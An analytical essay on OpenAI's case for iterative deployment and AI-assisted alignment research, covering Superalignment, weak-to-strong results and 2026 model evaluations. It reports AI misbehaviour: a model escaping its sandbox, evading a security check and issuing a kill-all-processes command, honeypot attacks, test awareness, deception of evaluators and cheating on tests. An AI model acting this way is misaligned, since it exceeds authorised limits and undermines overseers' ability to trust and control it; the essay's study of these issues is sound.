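# OpenAI's argument that solving alignment requires gradual deployment and more capable models

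## What OpenAI argued, and the three premises it rests on

OpenAI has argued since 2022 that to make advanced AI safe, developers have to build capable systems, release them gradually, learn from what goes wrong, and use the systems themselves in safety research, because nobody can solve the problem by settling the theory first. On this view, a long pause would delay safety research along with everything else. The company's leaders have restated the argument several times with varying strength, and they attached conditions to it early on.

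### Alignment, training and release

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives examples of failure: a system might cause unintended harm while acting for its user, steer people into doing things they otherwise wouldn't, or undermine human control.

The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. They train a model rather than write its behaviour by hand. They run huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the model's answers, and the training pushes the model towards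 the kind they prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers therefore understand the training procedure far better than the model it produces. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI "grown more than designed" and described the company's largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Pachocki considers generalisation the central problem. A model learns good behaviour in training and then has to apply it in situations that look quite different.

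In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI said that after training a model, it tests the model, brings in outside experts, trains away some of the bad behaviour, builds monitoring, and then opens the model to a steadily wider group of people. This work took more than six months for GPT-4, one of the most capable models in existence in early 2023. OpenAI also keeps its most capable models on its own computers and lets outside software call them from there, so it can watch for misuse and stop it. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

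People who want a pause start from much the same facts. In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose the pause if the labs refused. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories argued that such systems might lead to superintelligence and a grave risk to civilisation, that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether to take that risk, and that developers should build stronger systems only once they are confident they can manage the risks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a moratorium on superintelligence. The call had over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% of US adults in an accompanying poll agreed that nobody should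 develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

That puts the proof before the building. OpenAI's argument reverses the order, because its authors doubt that anyone can get the proof without building.

The two camps now partly overlap. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, though they did not ask for a slowdown now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pachocki signed, and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

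### The argument from 2022 to 2026

*Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu of OpenAI, was the first full statement of the argument. They proposed trying to align highly capable systems to learn which techniques work and where they break. Their early results came from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained further on human feedback. People preferred its answers to those of a model 100 times larger without such training, and the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's initial training. Some paying customers found InstructGPT noticeably less creative, which the researchers had not learned from public benchmarks.

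The three researchers acknowledged that human feedback works only where the human can tell good work from bad, so they also trained models to help people judge. When one model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, people found 50% more flaws in the summaries on average.

The last and most ambitious part of the plan was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can. Nobody knew an alignment method that would keep working however capable systems became, and Leike, Schulman and Wu thought finding one was probably very difficult, so they chose this more limited goal. They argued that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers could move to reviewing. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general system or one much smarter than people.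 Each generation would then help to align its successor. They acknowledged that the plan could fail because the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it properly first.

*Planning for AGI and Beyond*, written by chief executive Sam Altman and published in February 2023, extended OpenAI's argument from the laboratory to society. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop AGI's development forever, given how much good it could do. But he wrote that ideas that seem right in theory tend to play out strangely in practice, so the company wanted to release weaker versions first and reduce the number of situations in which humanity gets only one attempt. Gradual release would also give institutions time to understand the technology,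 adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. Altman also noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without seeing how people used the technology.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman also supported independent audits before new releases and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. He wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models, and that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size. He pointed to OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped investors' returns and put a nonprofit in control, as protection against the temptation to release something dangerous for money.

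Five months later, the company assigned a team to the research plan and set a four-year deadline, as Leike explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

By 2025, OpenAI was describing AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concluded that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took this as a move away from mathematical proof and towards testing. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that it seemed strange to rely less on any available tool. OpenAI did not abandon theory entirely, and in the same statement it hoped that future AI could make formal verification, the mathematical checking of a system against a specification, practical at a scale beyond what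 people can manage.

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, made the argument as part of a much larger programme. They compared AI to the electrification of rural America and set three goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They discussed alignment under the first goal. By March 2028, they wrote, AI systems working with OpenAI's staff may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, and researchers will need such systems in order to make sufficient progress on alignment. They also wanted power over AI to be spread broadly, and an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow them down when necessary.

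Three months later, Pachocki gave two examples of methods that had grown out of general progress in AI: human feedback training and chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written-out reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring became possible only when developers built models that reason in words. But Pachocki said the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was a different one, that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI.

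### The argument as premises

None of these documents sets the reasoning out as a formal argument. Put together, they come to three premises.

1. **Some failures and social effects show only in use.** A laboratory cannot foresee everything that people will do with a model, nor everything the model will do in their hands. OpenAI repeated the point in July 2026, when limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that its tests had missed, as it reported in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

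2. **Alignment research needs capable models.** It needs them as objects of study, because some problems do not exist in weaker systems, and it needs them as research workers, because the problem may be too large for people alone.

3. **Holding back training lets unused computing power build up.** Chips and data centres would go on improving during a pause, and whoever resumed training could use all of it at once, so progress would be more abrupt. This unused capacity is the "compute overhang". Altman wrote in 2023 that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come early and for the passage from there to far more capable systems, the takeoff, to be slow. One reason was that an early start leaves less of an overhang.

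The conclusion is that developers should keep building, and keep releasing what they build in steps.

Each premise supports a different part of that conclusion. The first supports releasing models, but it gives no reason to train a stronger one until people have learned what they can from the present one. The second supports building stronger models but not releasing them, because a lab could study a model and use it as a researcher without selling access to it. Only the third counts directly against waiting. Someone could accept the first two and still favour a pause of a few years to study existing models, and OpenAI needs the third premise (or the defensive argument that Pachocki prefers) to answer that person. The argument also assumes, as OpenAI made explicit in 2025, that progress is continuous enough for people to learn about each system from the one before it.

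### Helpful, necessary or enough

The implications of the second premise depend on whether capable models are helpful, necessary, or sufficient for solving alignment. If they are only helpful, a pause slows alignment research, and that loss can be weighed against the pause's benefits. If they are necessary, alignment cannot be solved without them, however long developers wait, though today's models might already be capable enough. If they are sufficient, developers could solve alignment by building them and putting them to work, and delay would do mostly harm.

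| Text | Claim about capable models | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2022 | Aligned systems can advance alignment research, and may eventually take over almost all of the mental work | Helpful, with "enough" as a goal |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Safety and capabilities "often" have to advance together | Necessary in many cases |
| OpenAI, April 2023 | The best safety work so far came from the most capable models, which follow instructions better | Helpful |
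| OpenAI, March 2025 | Greater intelligence can help to align superintelligence, but this is "not yet proven" | Helpful, as an unproven belief |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Sufficient progress on alignment will need AIs that iterate alongside researchers | Necessary |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | A satisfactory theory of generalisation is unlikely soon without more powerful AI | Probably necessary for the theory, and not enough so far |

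OpenAI's claim became stronger between 2023, when Altman wrote "often", and 2026, when Altman and Pachocki wrote "need". They used "need" in two different ways, saying in one place that researchers need AI systems to make "fast and deep progress" and in another that they need them to make sufficient progress. The two are connected because Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to set the speed of the field within a few years, and alignment research at human speed could not keep up. Their claim of necessity therefore depends at least partly on how fast everyone else is going, and it is weaker if the world has agreed to go slowly.

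Leike, Schulman and Wu came closest to saying that capable models would be enough. They hoped one sufficiently aligned research system could help solve all the remaining problems, but they presented this as an aim and listed reasons it might fail. By September 2026, Pachocki judged that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

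### The conditions of 2023

The case for deployment in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* was conditional. Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift at some point, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The harms included helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. Altman did not specify how far the balance would have to shift, or who would decide whether it had.

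Altman also thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. He thought developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, even if the technical problem of alignment did not require it, because society might need time to adapt. In July 2026 he gave nearly the same reason for saying that "we may have to pace" AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

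Right after arguing that safety and capabilities advance together, Altman added the remaining condition, that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. A company could improve its safety methods every year and still fail this demanding standard. But Altman proposed no way to measure either kind of progress, so nobody outside OpenAI could use the standard to hold the company to account.

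OpenAI later stated some of this more firmly. In 2025 it said that if a model was too risky for ordinary release, it might confine the model to a controlled setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs. In September 2026, weeks after *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in the company's frontier training, OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop any system it could not sufficiently safeguard if going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. Unlike the 2023 passage on slowing down, which referred to coordination among developers, this commitment did not depend on anyone else.

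## Learning about safety by releasing models in steps

OpenAI's first premise is that some failures appear only once a model is in use. The company looks for these failures through iterative deployment, in which it releases successively stronger models and applies what it learns from each one to the next.

### The feedback loop

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed this method. The model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then went through a period of restricted internal use. Automated monitors checked its activity and alerted people who could stop it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, states that this experience shaped the safeguards for customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users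 and outside developers due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities.

When a failure turns up at any stage, OpenAI can write a test for it and train the next model to avoid it. It builds some of its tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. It also uses reports from users in training. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and that the main source of this improvement was answers ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong.

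The case for releasing models to outsiders is strongest when the aim is to learn about misuse, because a company's staff cannot think of every way people might abuse its product. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. About two years later, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often differed from what the company had feared most, and that existing tests had limitations.

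Misalignment is different because the fault is in the model, and ordinary work by employees can reveal it. But the public gives the model many more tasks, and a failure that happens once in a million tasks would probably not appear in 50,000 tasks inside the company.

Society can adapt gradually, as Altman wanted in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, only if the public has the technology. OpenAI said in April 2023 that first-hand experience had already improved the public discussion. This benefit is hard to measure, and it depends on how much time people get between releases. Astra came out less than two months after its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and few legislatures can learn much from one model in that time.

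### Continuous and discontinuous progress

How much developers can learn about the next model from the current one depends on how different the two are. OpenAI described two possibilities in 2025. If progress is discontinuous, AI will go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, and the only way to practise for that change is to treat today's systems as more dangerous than they look. If progress is continuous, the current model's failures are a fair guide to the next one's, and keeping the model from users means losing information about those failures. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second.

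OpenAI's example of the old view was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI at first released only a smaller version, citing the risk of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". In 2025 the company described this as "outsized caution" that made sense only to people who expected a sudden jump.

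Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2 and rejected this account. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment, and that nobody had based the decision on AGI arriving suddenly. Nolan reported that Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof he thought the new account set up, under which people who raise concerns are alarmists and need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before the company will act. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

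Brundage seems right about the history, since a staged release makes sense on either view of progress. His reading of the burden of proof is less certain, because OpenAI wrote in the same document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, which is close to the opposite of the rule he describes. But the GPT-2 example invites the bad inference that a precaution was a mistake because the harm never came. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) makes this point well. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, but nobody can recall a model once others have copies. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI test whether the model was harmless while the company could still switch it off.

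Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025 but disagreed about what comes later. He considered GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models plausible cases of discontinuous progress, and expected more important ones in which existing safety methods stop working. Failures would probably become much more dangerous at the same time, because greater capability causes both. He concluded that iterative deployment works well only when developers also rely on it to learn when they should stop.

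Robert Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes, and that OpenAI's new systems may differ a lot from its old ones. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that insights from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI soon had an example of a model that behaved very differently from earlier ones. The company had built it to work alone for very long periods, and some staff were using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment they worked in, but this one kept trying. In one test, staff asked it to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal Slack. The task came from a public benchmark whose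 instructions asked for entries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After about an hour, the model got out of its sandbox and posted its entry on GitHub. Another time, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it got around the check and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI had not caught this in its existing tests, and many of its controls checked only one action at a time. A long-running model can take steps that each look acceptable but together amount to something no one would have approved.

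OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Its models had also been forgetting instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them. It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

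This is good evidence that use can reveal problems that tests don't, and that a developer can act on them. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. The replay covered a small number of cases, OpenAI published no figures for it, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the reconstructed settings. OpenAI also graded the results itself. It rated as low in severity a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

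OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But the users were employees, and the company was monitoring the model and could withdraw it at any time. Because OpenAI found these failures without any customers using the model, the case supports limited, monitored use but gives little reason to go on to public release. If anything, it is a reason to keep such a model in-house for longer. Public release might reveal rarer failures, but the public would bear any resulting harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual rollouts can expose people to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

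### The honeypot test, and the model after Astra

OpenAI also has evidence that lessons can carry over from one model to the next. During a cybersecurity test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI based a new test on the incident. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to capture a hidden "flag". It then planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where it was easier to get but off limits. Security researchers call such bait a honeypot. A well-aligned model should leave the second flag alone however often its legitimate attempts fail.

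*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the off-limits targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra left those targets alone even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI said it had not trained Astra on honeypots built to resemble this test, although it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This suggests that Astra applied a general lesson from its training in an unfamiliar setting.

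In most of OpenAI's other comparisons the gap between the two models is smaller:

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the honeypot, at maximum reasoning effort | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempts to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get around other warnings and access limits | 64% | 19% |
| Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
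| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI chose some of the tasks to provoke failures, so the rows are not comparable. For the last row, which comes closest to ordinary use, OpenAI had each model produce the next turn in 54,218 past coding tasks and simulated the responses of the software tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

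A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that large gains close to the Hugging Face incident and smaller ones elsewhere are what one would expect if OpenAI had fixed particular failures but not their cause. It adds that a model could easily recognise the honeypot as a test, and that Astra reasoned about its grading in about half of the runs. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because by the post's own figures Sol reasoned about its grading in nearly all of its runs and still attacked the honeypot in most of them. But the published results can't rule out that Astra responds differently when it suspects a test.

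Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in the real world, since the test used only two planted services. Outside evaluators also found reasons for doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulated environment without telling it whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacking open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

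In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions. OpenAI had just reported improvements in both areas in the earlier Astra model, so such gains do not automatically carry over from one version to the next. However, OpenAI caught the problem before any customer had the model, and it stopped, as Mowshowitz had said a developer must be able to do.

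### Objections and OpenAI's replies

Learning from failure works only if people can see the failure and recover from it. A model might behave well because people are watching, or because it has not yet had a chance to do serious damage. It would then pass every round of the loop until its first informative failure, which could be irreversible. The July case included a small, harmless example of something OpenAI could not undo. The company quickly closed the model's GitHub entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and a series of record-setting entries built on it.

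OpenAI's main reply is constrained deployment, which its 2025 account allows for models too risky to release normally. It also stacks safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail before harm occurs. Developers now use such constraints. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and that OpenAI was preparing to release a similar model to a small set of companies. These constraints limit the damage from a first failure, but they don't make good behaviour any more informative. Mowshowitz also doubts that stacking safeguards helps much against a very capable model, because the skills that defeat one mostly defeat the others.

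Releases also affect competitors. Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a starting gun that massively increased use of and spending on AI, and noted that rivals can copy or reverse-engineer a model once they can access it. OpenAI has only a partial answer. In 2023 it called for effective global governance of AI "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". Such governance would help with a race, but calling for it does not show that OpenAI's own releases don't speed one up. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that people judged ChatGPT's release by whether they expected continuous progress. This does not answer the objection, because a release can speed up a race whether or not progress is continuous. Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment was mainly a business decision, and that the safety case happened to support it for the time being.

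A lab can avoid some of this by using a model only internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did so in August 2026 with a system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily and which it had no plans to release. This approach lets a lab learn about misalignment from its staff's use of the model, but the lab learns very little about misuse, and the public gets no time to adapt.

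Releasing models in steps does not prevent harm that happens in-house during development, and by 2026 such harm was no longer hypothetical. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta had reported models escaping their sandboxes in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

OpenAI accepts this point. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whatever the plans for its release. But Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level, and it had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so this rule had not yet applied to the models that were involved. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety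 documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that an aspiration for now. A developer would then have to argue that a training run is safe before anyone has used the resulting model, and much of the evidence would have to come from earlier models.

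## Using capable models to do alignment research: the Superalignment plan and after

OpenAI's second premise is that alignment research needs capable models, both as specimens to study and as research workers.

### Models as objects of study

Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". But neither of his two examples, human feedback training and chain-of-thought monitoring, shows that alignment research has to wait for stronger models. Human feedback training is older than the models that made it famous. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) cites work on it going back to 2017, three years before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers. Chain-of-thought monitoring fits Pachocki's point better because it depends on reasoning models, but he valued it mainly as a way to monitor the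 extra capability that comes from reasoning. If developers had stopped before reasoning models, they would have lacked this tool but also had much less need for it.

Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, offers better evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). When developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, nobody knew whether the resulting models would stay aligned. Among the worrying early models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests and OpenAI's o1 often deceived its evaluators. Leike's colleagues then found that fairly simple additions to the training data cut one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to roughly zero. They could hardly have tested that fix on models that did not yet misbehave in this way.

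So some problems probably do need stronger models. To see how this affects the case for a pause, suppose alignment consists of 100 problems, and researchers can study 60 of them on existing models but need the next generation for the other 40. That generation will arrive in one year, or in two if developers pause training for a year.

If researchers solve 20 problems a year, the pause does not delay them. The first 60 problems take three years, so the new models arrive in time with or without the pause, and the researchers finish everything in five years. With the pause, they will also have solved 40 problems, rather than 20, by the time the stronger models exist. If they solve 60 problems a year, however, they run out of work after one year and sit idle for the second. The pause then delays the whole project by a year with no safety benefit. A permanent pause would leave 40 problems unsolved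 at either rate.

How much a short pause would set back alignment research therefore depends on how many unsolved problems existing models can help with. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and then its chief scientist, wrote that researchers could use "today's models", the best of which was GPT-4, to study many of the problems.

The example leaves out the possibility that the next generation of models would do some of the research itself. This was the main idea of the Superalignment plan.

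### The Superalignment plan of July 2023

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, thought such systems could arrive within the decade. They expected training on human feedback to fail for these systems because people could no longer reliably judge the results. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and would consider them solved only if the evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

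The team would not try to align superintelligence directly. It would build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at roughly the level of a human researcher, and give it the problem. The plan had four steps:

1. **Train the researcher on work that people struggle to judge.** Other AI systems would help people to evaluate it, which is called scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can supervise to tasks they can't.
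2. **Check the result.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the neural network.
3. **Test the checks.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.
4. **Scale up.** OpenAI would run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger systems.

Leike told AXRP that the first automated researchers would probably start by helping to align their successors, not superintelligence. Each version would help align the next, as in the 2022 plan.

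Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks because the work left to people limits total output. If people's time is the bottleneck and they still do 10% of the work, output can rise at most tenfold. The limit is a hundredfold if they do 1%, and a thousandfold if they do 0.1%. He expected the industry to automate ordinary machine learning engineering without his help. His team's job was to automate the parts specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

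### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. People cannot yet practise supervising a model smarter than they are, so Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some errors. They then trained a much stronger model on these flawed labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

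They measured how much of the gap between the weak model and this ceiling the strong model recovered:

recovered gap = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60, the ceiling is 90, and the strong model scores 84 after learning from the weak model's labels. The fraction of the gap recovered is (84 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the weak model's mistakes.

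On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. This was encouraging because the simplest thing for GPT-4 to learn would have been to copy the weaker model, including its mistakes. When the researchers changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, even where they disagreed with the labels, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

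The results were worse on the task closest to alignment. Human feedback training uses a reward model, which predicts which of several answers people will prefer. When strong models learned to make these predictions from weak labels, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also tried a version of Leike's chain of successors, in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one. This helped on chess puzzles, but only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. They concluded that human feedback methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

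The experiment was easier than the real problem in one important way, because the strong models were trained on a lot of human writing that included work of the standard the researchers wanted from them. A superhuman model would have few examples of superhuman work in its training data.

### The compute pledge and Leike's resignation

The team lasted less than a year. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024) that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman and staff forced Altman's return. One said the problem had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

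The pledge was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, with the new team as its main bet, so other teams' work might have counted toward the pledge. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether it was keeping the promise.

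Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point", as CNN (2024) reported. He added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. According to Quartz, the company said its other research groups would absorb the work.

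In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI. They called for rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They still counted scalable oversight among the hard problems to solve, and said they would delay releases if safety required it. They did not mention the 20% pledge. Altman separately agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

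Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting the plan, but he had not given up on it. He went on to work at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that John Schulman, one of his two co-authors on OpenAI's 2022 research plan, did too. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike still wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He is more optimistic than he was in 2022, although he calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

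His resignation is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research. It does count against OpenAI's assumption that a developer will devote the computing power and staff time that capable models need to help with alignment. By most accounts, OpenAI used those resources elsewhere when it had to choose in 2023 and 2024.

### Automated research in 2026

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It also said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman set both goals in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

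The figure of 3.1 measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. This is well short of the 99% automation Leike had in mind. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by stage, such as designing or running experiments, but did not separate alignment research from work on capabilities. An outsider can't tell from these figures how much the agents are helping with alignment.

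Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues had set. Two human researchers had spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics tasks they had not seen before, and 47% on coding. But when Anthropic tried the method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

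The agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore its teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It had deliberately chosen a research problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader test in which Claude tried to fix ten kinds of alignment failure. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because Claude could test and revise its ideas and the researchers could not. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin of 20%.

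Anthropic then tried something close to the chain of successors in the Superalignment plan. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 a stronger model to align, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. This is the best published evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But the scores came from benchmarks and simulated conversations, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

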